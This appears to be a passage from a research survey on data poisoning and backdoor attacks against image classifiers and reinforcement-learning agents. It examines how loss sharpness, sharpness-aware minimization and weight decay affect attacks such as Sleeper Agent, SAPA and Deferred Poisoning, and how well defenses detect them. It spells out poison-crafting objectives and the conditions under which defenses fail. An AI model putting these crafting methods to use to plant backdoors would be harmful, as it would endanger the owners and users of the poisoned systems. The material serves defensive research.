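Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had proposed detecting poisoned models from the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, then found a case in which this can't work. He studied kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs and that behaves like a very wide neural network. The attacker adds a tight cluster of mislabelled examples, and the owner later meets a triggered input at distance $r$ from the cluster. If the poisons raise the model's output there by $\Delta f$, the slope of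 the output adds curvature of

$$\Lambda=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. With $\ell=1$ and $\Delta f=1$, the added curvature is 1 at $r=1$ but only 0.01 at $r=0.1$. The triggered input then sits almost at the top of the hill that the poisons built, where the ground is level, and the backdoor works at full strength.

In deep networks, the distance between internal representations is what matters. Granziol shows that triggered pictures from all classes end up in a small region near the attacker's chosen class. In his CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests with a 110-layer network, backdoors began to work at lower shares of poisoned data than were needed for the trigger to show up in the main direction of curvature. His theory assumes that the poisons dominate the model's behavior at the trigger, and he didn't measure how far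 real networks depart from that assumption.

### Moving the weights instead

Measurements in weight space are less consistent. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) computed the curvature of $L$ on the clean training set and found backdoored models in sharper minima than clean ones. The paper suggests that this is because a backdoored model has to learn two kinds of data at once. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) makes the same observation and supports it with a theorem in which the backdoored model's loss has the larger smoothness constant. That constant is only an upper bound on the curvature, so it doesn't determine the curvature at the trained solution.

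*BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and measured curvature separately on clean and poisoned pictures. Most backdoored models were fairly flat on clean pictures. Where the attacker used the same trigger for every picture, the loss on poisoned pictures could be flatter still. A model can be fairly flat and yet sharper than its clean counterpart, so these findings don't directly contradict each other. But they show that an owner can't expect the loss to be most sensitive to weight changes on the poisoned pictures.

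### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary sharpness misses badly trained or tampered models for two reasons: it examines the model at a single point, and it averages over the whole training set. Their own measure, directional sharpness, instead follows the model as it moves:

1. Start from the finished weights and draw a random batch of 16 clean training pictures.
2. Record the batch loss $L_t$ and an estimate $s_t$ of the sharpness of $L$ on that batch.
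3. Take one small SAM training step on the batch, then repeat with a new batch, ten times in all.
4. Compute the standard deviation of $\log(s_t^2/L_t)$ over the ten steps.

The estimate $s_t$ is the radius times the length of the gradient, with each weight scaled by its size. This scaling addresses the problem that ordinary sharpness changes when all the weights shrink or grow. Near a minimum where $L=\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, if we ignore the weight scaling, the gradient is $h\theta$ and $s^2/L=2\rho^2h$, so dividing by $L_t$ leaves a quantity that depends on the curvature $h$ and not on how far the model is from the minimum. Directional sharpness therefore measures how much the curvature varies from batch to batch and step to step, and a model that is equally sharp everywhere would score low.

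Small batches matter because gradients of different pictures can cancel. If one picture pulls a weight by +10 and another by −10, the average gradient is zero and the full-data estimate shows a flat model, while a batch of one picture shows a gradient of 10. Tan and colleagues prove that, when the gradients almost cancel, the gap between the mean squared estimate on batches of size $B$ and the squared full-data estimate is about

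$$\frac{\rho^2}{B}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|g_i\|^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of picture $i$. That faulty training makes gradients cancel is an assumption, which they base on earlier observations of backdoors and memorized examples.

They then compared pairs of models with matching test accuracy, one clean and one faulty. Each ratio below is the faulty model's value for a measure divided by the clean model's.

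| Faulty model | Directional sharpness | Ordinary sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong labels | 5.6 | 1.01 |
| 1% wrong labels | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Coloured square that gives away the label | 12 | 1.04 |
| BadNets backdoor, VGG-16 | 16 | 1.7 |
| BadNets backdoor, ResNet-18 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| SAPA backdoor, ResNet-18 | about 62 | 4.6 |

BadNets is an older backdoor attack with a visible patch. In both BadNets tests and the SAPA test, the attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10.

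Smoothing the attacker's loss didn't hide the trace in the training loss. He and colleagues designed SAPA to keep $Q$ low around the surrogate, but the SAPA model still stood out more than any other in the table by both measures. This is unsurprising, because the uphill step in SAPA's backdoor concerns the loss on triggered pictures, and nothing in the crafting objective rewards a flat $L$ on clean ones.

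The result also doesn't show that the sharpness step made the trace larger. Tan and colleagues had no ordinary Sleeper Agent model to compare with, SAPA's backdoor differs from BadNets in many ways besides that step, and they report only one pair of models for each setting. They describe SAPA as an adaptive attack, but its attacker smooths a different loss and doesn't try to lower directional sharpness. An attacker who did try might hide better.

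An auditor would also struggle to tell poisoning from other causes of sharpness. Mislabeling one percent of the examples raised directional sharpness eightfold with no attacker involved. A clean VGG-16 scored 5.7 when trained with ordinary SGD and 1.1 when trained with SAM. That fivefold difference is larger than the fourfold difference between the clean and BadNets versions of ResNet-18. The auditor therefore needs reference models trained in the same way as the model under test.

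The measurement also uses the clean training set, but a victim who collected poisoned pictures from the web has only the poisoned version. With 1% poison, a batch of 16 contains no poisoned pictures about 85% of the time, so using the poisoned set might not change the score much, though nobody has tested this. Either way, the score detects a disturbance in how the model fits clean pictures and can't identify the poisoned ones.

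### Poisons made to sharpen the loss

An attacker can also make sharpness the goal. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that leaves a model with fairly normal accuracy but makes it easy to fool later, with small deliberate changes to its inputs or even with natural noise. The loss is again sharp with respect to the pixels. If it curves steeply around each picture, a slight change to the picture is enough to cause an error.

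To craft the poisons, the attacker alternates between two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a surrogate on both the clean and the poisoned pictures. In the second, the attacker freezes the surrogate and adjusts the pixels to minimize

$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)-\operatorname{tr}(H^\top H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The trace is the sum of the squares of all its entries, so subtracting it rewards curvature. Computing $H$ takes about 8 seconds for one CIFAR-10 picture. Multiplying $H$ by a single unit vector $v$ takes about 0.008 seconds, and since $\|Hv\|^2$ is never larger than the trace, the attacker maximizes that instead.

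He, Tian and colleagues altered every training image by at most 3 pixel steps, using a single pretrained VGG16 to craft the changes. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images kept its accuracy of 72%. The smallest change that fooled it, as measured by the DeepFool attack, fell from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's size.

The damage was easier to see on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of a VGG16 fell from 89% to 75%, which an owner might well notice. Gaussian noise on the test pictures lowered the clean model's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned model's from 75% to 45%. The attack also needs a large share of the pictures to be poisoned. At 20%, two of the three methods for fooling the model needed changes at least as large as for a clean model, and DeepFool needed slightly smaller ones (1.03% against 1.19%). All three needed clearly smaller changes only when 40% or more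 of the pictures were poisoned.

The researchers also ran this test on a VGG16 with a SAPA backdoor. The smallest change to a clean image that fooled the model was 10% to 28% smaller than for a clean model, depending on the search method. Deferred Poisoning reduced the smallest change by 47% to 73%. By this measure, the SAPA model is only slightly more fragile than a clean one, although its directional sharpness was far from normal in the other study.

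Training the victim with SAM didn't help against Deferred Poisoning. The smallest change with which a one-step attack succeeded was 0.57% with SAM and 0.58% without it, compared with 1.86% for a clean model. He, Tian and colleagues think this is because SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights, while their poisons sharpen it with respect to the pixels. When they trained the victim to directly reduce the loss's curvature with respect to the pixels, the figure rose to 1.72%.

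## What happens when the victim is trained with SAM

SAM didn't help against Deferred Poisoning, but the other attacks change where the weights end up, and SAM could either weaken or strengthen them. If a poisoned model sits in a sharp region of the training loss $L$, SAM should lead training to different weights and weaken the attack. But SAM also lowers the loss at nearby weights, so a feature that helps the model fit the poisoned data, such as a trigger, may become harder to remove.

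### The cost of ignoring a poison

The outcome should depend partly on whether a model can fit the poisoned data without learning the behavior the attacker wants. Suppose training could end at either of two solutions. At one, the attack works, the loss $L$ is 0.001, and the curvature $h$ in the steepest direction is 100. At the other, the poison has no effect and $h$ is 20. Moving the weights a distance $\rho$ raises the loss by up to about $\tfrac12 h\rho^2$, and SAM approximately minimizes $L$ plus this rise.

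If the attacker keeps the correct labels, as in gradient matching and Sleeper Agent, a model unaffected by the poison still fits every picture, so $L$ stays at 0.001. If the attacker pastes a trigger onto some pictures and relabels them, a model unaffected by the trigger doesn't fit those pictures. If it gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.001, each relabelled picture has a loss of 6.9. Relabelling 1% of the pictures then adds 0.069 to the average loss, and relabelling 5% adds 0.345.

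| Solution | $L$ plus its rise, radius 0.01 | $L$ plus its rise, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| Model ignores the poison, correct labels | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| Model ignores the poison, 1% relabelled | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Model ignores the poison, 5% relabelled | 0.347 | 0.371 |

With correct labels, SAM's objective is lower at the solution without the attack, and the gap is much wider at the larger radius. When 5% of the images are relabelled, the objective is lower at the solution where the attack works. When 1% are relabelled, which solution has the lower objective depends on the radius.

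These numbers are invented, and a backdoored solution isn't necessarily the sharper one, since *BackdoorBench* found flat loss on some poisoned images. SAM also acts on each training step rather than choosing between two finished solutions. Still, the published experiments do differ in the labels, the share of poison and the radius.

### SAM victims in the SAPA experiments

He et al. crafted poisons for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18 and trained ResNet-18 victims on them, once with ordinary SGD and once with SAM. The targeted and backdoor attacks altered 1% of the training images, changing pixel values by up to 16 steps. The availability attack altered every training image by up to 8 steps. Success rate measures the targeted and backdoor attacks. Accuracy on clean test images measures the availability attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

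| Attack | Measure | SGD victim | SAM victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | Success | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| Sleeper Agent with the sharpness step | Success | 97.1% | 85.3% |
| Gradient matching | Success | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Gradient matching with the sharpness step | Success | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Error-minimizing | Clean accuracy | 21.2% | 28.9% |
| Error-minimizing with the sharpness step | Clean accuracy | 10.9% | 11.3% |

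Training the victim with SAM weakened the backdoor, lowering the success rates of both versions of Sleeper Agent by about 12 points. The sharpness-aware version kept its lead of roughly five points, but the sharpness step did not make the attack more resistant to SAM. The sharpness-aware version's odds of success fell about sixfold, compared with about threefold for the ordinary version. A backdoor that works on 80% of triggered pictures is a serious problem for the model's owner, so SAM is at best a partial defense here.

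The comparison has no error bars, but the same paper reports a standard error of 2.2 points for Sleeper Agent on ResNet-18s trained with SGD. If results for SAM victims vary about as much, the standard error of the difference is around 3 points, and a 12-point fall is unlikely to be chance. The table with these results calls for some caution because its figure for Sleeper Agent on VGG11 conflicts with another reported figure. However, its SGD figures for ResNet-18 are within about a point of those in the paper's main experiments.

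SAM made no visible difference to targeted attacks. The standard error for gradient matching is about 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point fall to an 11-point rise in success. That probably rules out a drop as large as the one for Sleeper Agent. Changing the optimizer from SGD to Adam had a larger effect than SAM, raising success from 73.1% to 80.2%.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument that SAM steers training away from sharp poisoned solutions. If it did, one would expect it to help against gradient-matching poisons, because their labels are correct. Perhaps the poisoned solution isn't particularly sharp in the weights. The sharp spots around effective poisons are in pixel space, where friendly noise disrupts them, and SAM doesn't change the images.

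He and colleagues report a radius of 0.05 for crafting the poison but don't state which radius their SAM victims used. A victim trained with a very small radius would behave almost like an SGD victim, so the targeted result doesn't rule out an effect at larger radii.

### Why SAM does little against learned shortcuts

With error-minimizing poisons in the training data, SAM raised clean accuracy by 7.7 points, about a tenth of the drop from the 94.8% that a ResNet-18 reaches when trained on clean data. SAM would steer training away from the shortcut in the added pattern only if that shortcut led to a sharp solution.

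Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measured this for several availability attacks. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and computed the sharpness of the training loss one layer at a time. With the other layers frozen, they searched for the move of length at most 0.05 in layer $l$ that changed the loss most:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le 0.05}\;\big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|.$$

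For most attacks, the layers of the poisoned model had lower sharpness than those of a model trained on clean data, and their sharpness fell further as training went on. This is probably because the poison pattern makes the labels very easy to predict. Once a network is almost certain of every label, a small change in its weights barely affects the loss.

The scale of the weights doesn't seem to explain the difference. Ye and colleagues also found that the poisoned models had smaller weights than models trained on clean data. Smaller weights raise the measured sharpness of networks with normalization layers, so if anything, the poisoned models should have looked sharper.

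The error-maximizing attack was the exception, as its layers didn't show the same low sharpness. SAM might therefore affect that attack more, but He and colleagues tested SAM training only on error-minimizing poisons.

The small recovery in accuracy may come from SAM changing which features the model learns, rather than from flatness. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM suppresses features the model has already learned well, which lets it learn the remaining ones. They found this effect on datasets with redundant or misleading features, where SGD tends to learn only the simplest one. An error-minimizing pattern is an extreme example of a simple, misleading feature. If SAM has the same effect on poisoned data, it would suppress the pattern a little and let the model learn more about the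 shapes of dogs and ships. Nobody has measured this on poisoned data.

Training with SAM did not protect the victim from the sharpness-aware poisons. Clean accuracy stayed near 11%, barely above guessing. The reason is clearer here. The attacker has already adjusted the pattern to work after SAM's uphill step, which changes the model's weights to raise the loss on the altered pictures, and a SAM victim computes its training gradient after the same kind of step.

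In the backdoor version, the attacker takes the uphill step on $Q$, the loss on triggered pictures, while the victim takes it on $L$. This difference may be why sharpness-aware crafting made the availability attack resistant to SAM but left the backdoor as vulnerable as before.

### Training with SAM to find poisoned pictures

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that SAM strengthens backdoors and used this as a defense. They start from detectors that look for poisoned pictures in a dataset. Such a detector trains a model on the suspect data, then flags pictures that produce a different internal response in the model from the rest of their class.

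These detectors work badly when the backdoor is weak. Zhang and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned images from 5% to 1% and halved the strength of the blended trigger. For the detectors they tried, the average chance of ranking a random poisoned image above a random clean one fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

To measure how strongly a model has learned a backdoor, they use trigger-activated change. For neuron $k$ in a chosen layer, it is the average difference between the neuron's output on a clean picture and on the same picture with the trigger:

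$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|f_k(x)-f_k(x\oplus p)\big\|.$$

A neuron with a high value responds strongly to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues measure the strength of the backdoor as the mean of the two highest values in the model. Across several attacks, detectors and poisoning rates, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance, which accounts for about half the variation. A model's owner can't compute it without knowing the trigger.

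However, a model's owner can choose to train with SAM. At a radius of 0.1, SAM strengthened the response of the neurons that reacted most to the trigger and sometimes weakened the response of the others. It also increased the trigger neurons' weights. Poisoned pictures moved further from the center of their labelled class, and the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate, rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for the BadNets attack and from 0.28 to 0.54 for the SSBA attack.

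Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model with SAM, rescale its features, and pass them to an existing detector. The rescaling is necessary because SAM also spreads out the clean pictures within each class. The rescaling uses a reference set of 250 clean pictures per class. The table shows average changes over ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5% of the pictures poisoned.

| Detector | Change in poisoned pictures caught (points) | Change in clean pictures wrongly flagged (points) |
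|---|---|---|
| Spectre | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| SCAn | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| Spectral Signature | +24.2 | −1.3 |
| Activation Clustering | +29.2 | +4.0 |
| Beatrix | +85.5 | −2.3 |

The mean of the first column is 34.38 percentage points, though Zhang and colleagues write this headline figure with a percent sign. Beatrix contributes half of the total gain, and without it the mean gain is 21.6 points. Beatrix also had the most room to improve, since it caught only 5% of the poisoned pictures in the Blended attack while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

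SAM's gains sometimes come with more false alarms. Without SAM, Activation Clustering caught 96.8% of the pictures poisoned by BadNets, with almost no false alarms. With SAM, it caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the clean pictures, which means throwing away about 6,300 clean pictures to remove about 2,400 poisoned ones.

Most of the improvement comes from SAM rather than the rescaling. For the Blended attack, Spectral Signature caught 32.9% of the poisoned images with neither, 60.4% with rescaling alone, 90.6% with SAM alone and 94.6% with both. Beatrix caught 5.0%, 27.1%, 79.8% and 99.8% in the same four settings.

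Detectors still struggled when very little of the data was poisoned. At 0.1% poison, they caught less than 60% of it on average even with SAM, though the backdoors succeeded only 31.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues base their claim that SAM strengthens backdoors on neuron responses and on how well the detectors work. They don't compare attack success rates between SAM-trained and ordinary models in the main paper.

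### The two-layer argument

Zhang and colleagues support the result with a proposition about a small network, which has one hidden layer and decides between two classes. Take a poisoned picture $\tilde x$ whose label is class 0. Hidden neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$, and its activation is $z_j=\langle w_j,\tilde x\rangle$ when that is positive. The network's output is

$$f=\sum_j a_j\max(z_j,0),$$

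and the probability of the wrong class is $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$. A neuron with a negative output weight $a_j$ therefore pushes the network towards the attacker's label.

A step of ordinary training with learning rate $\eta$ raises the activation of such a neuron by $\eta\,p\,|a_j|\,\|\tilde x\|^2$. SAM takes its uphill step first, and to first order in $\rho$ this has two effects:

- The network becomes less sure of the label. The wrong-class probability rises from $p$ to about $p+\rho\,p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|$, which makes the training push stronger.
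- The output weight moves towards zero, from $a_j$ to $a_j+\rho z_j/\|\nabla f\|$, which makes the push weaker.

SAM raises the activation more than ordinary training does when the first effect is larger, which happens if

$$|a_j|>\frac{z_j}{(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

For an active neuron, this is the condition in the proposition. Both cases can occur in a network with a single hidden neuron. We let $z=2$, $\|\tilde x\|=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, and compare the size of the push, $p|a|$, before and after the uphill step.

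| Output weight | Smallest $\lvert a\rvert$ that meets the condition | Push, ordinary training | Push, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=-1$ | 0.45 | 0.119 | 0.131 |
| $a=-0.2$ | 0.83 | 0.080 | 0.045 |

SAM strengthens the already important neuron by about 10% per step and slows the other by 44%. This fits the observation that the strongest trigger neurons grow while others shrink.

But the argument holds for any picture with label 0, poisoned or clean, so it describes how SAM reinforces features the network already relies on, not triggers in particular. It also compares single steps from the same weights, whereas the weights in two full training runs soon diverge. And SAM computes its uphill step from a whole batch, in which clean pictures usually make up at least 95% of the examples, so the step may barely raise the loss on the poisoned picture.

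The proposition also seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' account, in which SAM suppresses well-learned features. The two may apply at different stages of training or to different kinds of feature, but nobody has tested both on the same poisoned model.

### Reconciling the two backdoor results

He et al. found that SAM weakens the Sleeper Agent backdoor, but Zhang et al. found that SAM strengthens backdoors. Zhang et al. tested ten other attacks, most of which put the trigger into the training images and change their labels.

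The most likely explanation is that Sleeper Agent's trigger never appears in the training data. Recognizing the trigger therefore doesn't help the victim's model fit the training set, so neither ordinary training nor SAM directly strengthens a neuron's response to it. The response is a side effect of how the poisons change the weights. Recognizing a BadNets patch does lower $L$ immediately, so SAM reinforces it like any other useful feature.

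In the label-consistent attack, one of the ten, the attacker keeps the correct labels but distorts the training pictures so that the trigger is the easiest clue to learn, then pastes the trigger onto them. With SAM and rescaling, Beatrix caught 99.9% of these pictures, up from 2.2%, and Activation Clustering caught all of them, up from none. So SAM can make a backdoor easier to detect even when every label is correct, which suggests that the presence of the trigger in the training set matters more than the labels do.

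The two groups also measured different things, and their results could both hold for a single attack. Suppose the trigger adds 6 to the score of the attacker's class, and the true class of a typical picture leads by 5 without the trigger. The model then picks the attacker's class. If SAM raises the 6 to 8 and the 5 to 9, the model classifies the picture correctly. Trigger-activated change has gone up, because the neurons respond more strongly to the trigger, but the attack's success rate has gone down.

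Differences in SAM's radius could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 and found that a smaller radius may not fully strengthen the backdoor, while the radius used for He and colleagues' victim models is unknown. The share of poisoned data was 5% in one main experiment and 1% in the other, although SAM also helped detection at 1% and 0.5%.

None of this explains why SAM weakened Sleeper Agent but not targeted gradient matching. Both attacks match gradients, and in both the input that the attacker cares about is missing from the training set. One difference is that only Sleeper Agent retrains the surrogate while crafting the poisons. Its poisons may therefore become specialized to the solutions that the attacker's training method finds, and work less well when the victim uses another method. Retraining the surrogate with SAM would test this, and an attacker who expects SAM could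 easily do so.

A more direct experiment would train victim models with SGD and with SAM at several stated radii, on BadNets and on Sleeper Agent with the same share of poison, and report success rates and neuron responses. It would also show whether an owner can rely on SAM-based detection for Sleeper Agent, since the poisoned pictures could become harder to find if SAM weakens that backdoor.

Other methods of finding flat minima remain largely untested against these attacks. Weight averaging, for example, takes the mean of the weights from several points late in training and often ends in a flatter region, but nobody seems to have published a test of it, or of SAM's variants, on gradient-matching or error-minimizing poisons. SAM has a separate use in repairing already poisoned models, where the trigger neurons' weights shrink because the owner trains only on clean pictures, according to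 *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023).

### Backdoors in reinforcement learning

The most recent evidence on success rates comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how SAM and six other training techniques affect backdoors in agents that balance poles, land simulated spacecraft or control simulated robots. The attacker alters at most 0.4% of the agent's stored experience, adding a trigger to its observations and a reward for the action the attacker wants. As with BadNets, the trigger appears in the training data.

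When the attacker used SAM to train an agent from scratch, the backdoor's success rate barely changed. When the attacker instead downloaded a finished agent and trained it further with SAM, the backdoor worked better, and its success rate on the robotic tasks rose from 17.8% to 32.6%. Only the from-scratch case resembles an owner who trains on poisoned data, and in that case SAM neither removed the backdoor nor made it much stronger.

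Ma and colleagues also varied the radius, using one attack on two control tasks with an already trained agent. The attack succeeded 18.4% of the time without SAM, 30.5% at a radius of 0.01, 35.4% at 0.02, 40.3% at 0.03, 35.5% at 0.04 and 29.1% at 0.05. Success was highest at the middle radius, but the evidence is noisy. The baseline has a spread of 10 points, and limiting the size of the weights, which Ma and colleagues describe as a mitigation, also raised success in this test, to between 23.8% and 31.1%.

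They offer a theorem for why SAM helps the attacker. Write $g$ for the gradient of the whole batch and $r$ for the part of it that is perpendicular to the backdoor's direction. SAM multiplies the influence of a backdoor example along that direction by

$$1+\rho\,\lambda_b\,\frac{\|r\|^2}{\|g\|^3},$$

where $\lambda_b$ is the curvature of the loss in the backdoor's direction. With $\rho=0.01$, $\lambda_b=100$, $\|g\|=1$ and a gradient that comes almost entirely from clean examples, the influence doubles. The sharper the loss is along the backdoor's direction, the harder SAM pushes that way. This is the opposite of the idea that SAM avoids a sharp backdoor, because here SAM flattens the loss by fitting the backdoor examples faster.

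The theorem makes the strong assumptions that all backdoor examples push the weights in exactly the same direction, that the curvature along this direction acts independently of all other directions, and that the curvature stays fixed as the examples' influence changes. Like the two-layer argument, the result would apply equally to any small group of consistent clean examples.

The measurements of the loss itself don't depend on the theorem. Backdoor attacks made the training loss much sharper and more erratic. SAM reduced this sharpness to an average of 2.11% of its former level, but the backdoors survived. Ma and colleagues suggest that owners watch for abnormal sharpness during training as a sign of a backdoor, but an agent trained with SAM could show little sharpness and still respond to the trigger.

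## Weight decay and other regularizers

Most image-training recipes include weight decay, so a victim model's owner will probably use it even if they have never heard of SAM. In a network with normalization layers, shrinking the weights alone increases the measured sharpness. Weight decay therefore does not necessarily favor flat minima, even though Foret and colleagues' bound combines sharpness with the size of the weights.

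### Weight scale and sharpness

A normalization layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. If every group of weights feeds into such a layer, multiplying all the weights by a constant $c>0$ doesn't change the output:

$$L(c\theta)=L(\theta).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$, once and then again, gives

$$\nabla L(c\theta)=\frac1c\,\nabla L(\theta),\qquad \nabla^2L(c\theta)=\frac1{c^2}\,\nabla^2L(\theta).$$

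Halving the weights ($c=\tfrac12$) therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. Also, $L(\tfrac12\theta+v)=L(\theta+2v)$, so the sharpness of the halved network at radius 0.05 is exactly the sharpness of the original at radius 0.1. Here are two networks that make identical predictions, with invented numbers for the first:

| Quantity | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
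| Length of the weight vector | 10 | 5 |
| Radius 0.05 as a share of that length | 0.5% | 1% |
| Length of the gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Largest curvature $h$ | 4 | 16 |
| Rise in $L$ from curvature, $\tfrac12h\rho^2$ | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The attacker's loss $Q$ has the same property because it also depends only on the network's outputs. If one of these networks classifies the parrot as a dog, so does the other, although $S_Q$ differs between them. The effect of a given radius in sharpness-aware crafting therefore depends on the surrogate's weight decay. Stronger decay gives smaller weights, so a step of 0.05 is larger relative to them. He et al. don't report their weight decay, so readers can't convert their best radius into a fraction of the weight norm and reuse it on another surrogate.

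During training, the size of the weights settles at a balance. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras each gradient step makes them slightly longer, and weight decay makes them shorter. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, let each step multiply the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and write $G$ for the length the gradient would have if the weights had length 1. The two effects cancel when

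$$\|\theta\|^4\approx\frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}.$$

If $G$ stayed the same, halving the weights would take sixteen times as much weight decay, for example 0.008 instead of 0.0005.

### How weight decay can flatten a normalized network

*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) showed that weight decay and normalization together can move training toward flatter solutions, if flatness is measured independently of the scale of the weights. The paper uses spherical sharpness, the largest curvature of $L$ after rescaling the weights to length 1. By the formula above, spherical sharpness equals $\|\theta\|^2$ times the largest curvature at the actual weights.

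Their account has three stages:

1. Training gets close to a minimum, where gradients are small, so weight decay wins and the weights shrink.
2. As the weights shrink, the curvature rises. Each step of gradient descent in a valley of curvature $h$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta h$, so the steps start to overshoot by more and more once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20.
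3. Training hovers around the limit, and the small oscillations push the weights along the valley floor toward places with lower spherical sharpness.

In the last stage, the ordinary curvature, measured at the actual weights, stays near $2/\eta$ while the weights keep shrinking. If their length halves, spherical sharpness falls to a quarter of its earlier value, but this drop barely shows up in the ordinary curvature.

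Lyu and colleagues also trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set in every step. The model classified all the training images correctly after about 680 steps. Over about 47,000 further steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy rose to 84.3%. None of these later changes occurred without normalization or without weight decay. The proof covers only gradient descent on the full dataset with a small learning rate, whereas model owners in the poisoning experiments train on small random batches.

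In networks without normalization, rescaling the weights can also change sharpness without changing the function the network computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that this can make minima arbitrarily sharp in networks of rectifier units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $w$, and the output $a\max(wx,0)$. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with the desired output 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $aw=1$ computes the same function and fits perfectly, and the largest curvature there is $a^2+w^2$. That is 2 for $a=w=1$ and about 100 for $a=0.1$, $w=10$.

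In this example weight decay leads to the flattest version, because its penalty is also proportional to $a^2+w^2$. But the sharp and flat versions compute the same function, so a poison that works on one works on the other. A flatter victim model is safer only if the training that made it flat also changed the function. Researchers have proposed flatness measures meant to ignore scale, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) noted that rescaling individual neurons can still change them, and described the general problem as unsolved.

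### How weight decay could weaken a poison

Weight decay does change the function in networks without normalization. It penalizes large weights, and a model needs a large weight to make use of a faint feature. Take a linear model with output $ax_1+bx_2$. Five hundred clean examples have $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and the desired output 1. Five poisoned examples have $x_1=0$, a trigger of strength $x_2=s$, and the desired output 1. The owner minimizes

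$$500(1-a)^2+5(1-sb)^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

The trained model's response to the trigger is $sb=5s^2/(5s^2+\lambda)$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Response to the clean feature | Response to a strong trigger, $s=1$ | Response to a faint trigger, $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

A moderate penalty nearly removes the faint trigger but barely affects the strong one, which would suggest that weight decay helps more against small pixel changes than against a visible patch. But in a normalized network, the overall size of the weights doesn't limit how strongly the network responds to anything. Gradient-matching poisons, which keep their correct labels, also don't require the model to fit an extra feature as these triggers do.

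### Owners who retune the penalty

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied what happens when the owner chooses the strength of the penalty after the poisoning. They argue that earlier work exaggerated the danger by fixing the strength in advance. In their setting, the owner has a small trusted dataset $D_{\text{val}}$ and picks the strength $\lambda$ that gives the lowest error on it. The attacker knows this and picks poisons that raise the same error:

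$$\min_\lambda\max_{P}\;L(\theta^*;D_{\text{val}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\;L(\theta;D+P)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

In this availability attack, the attacker flips the labels of up to 35% of the training examples and optimizes their pixels, with no limit on how visible the changes are. The neural networks had two hidden layers and solved two-class problems, such as telling airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The owner trained on 5,000 examples and had another 500 or 1,000 trusted examples. The attacker restarted the network from new random weights at every update of the poisons.

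With no penalty, the networks' test error rose sharply as the share of poison grew. A large fixed penalty kept the error stable under attack but made it higher on clean data. When the owner tuned the penalty on the trusted set, the error rose only moderately under attack and, without an attack, was lower than with no penalty or the large one. The best penalty strength increased with the amount of poison. It increased fastest in the later layers, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take as a sign that the attack does more damage there. However, a separate penalty for each layer worked no better than a single one. Regularization helped the networks more than it helped logistic regression, a linear model.

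The result is good evidence that a fixed penalty is the wrong way to test weight decay as a defense against availability attacks. It is much weaker evidence about poisons crafted on a surrogate, because the attacker here knows the victim's whole training procedure and the largest network has 198,785 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. The parameter counts also imply that the networks have no normalization layers, so the penalty limits the function directly, as in the linear example.

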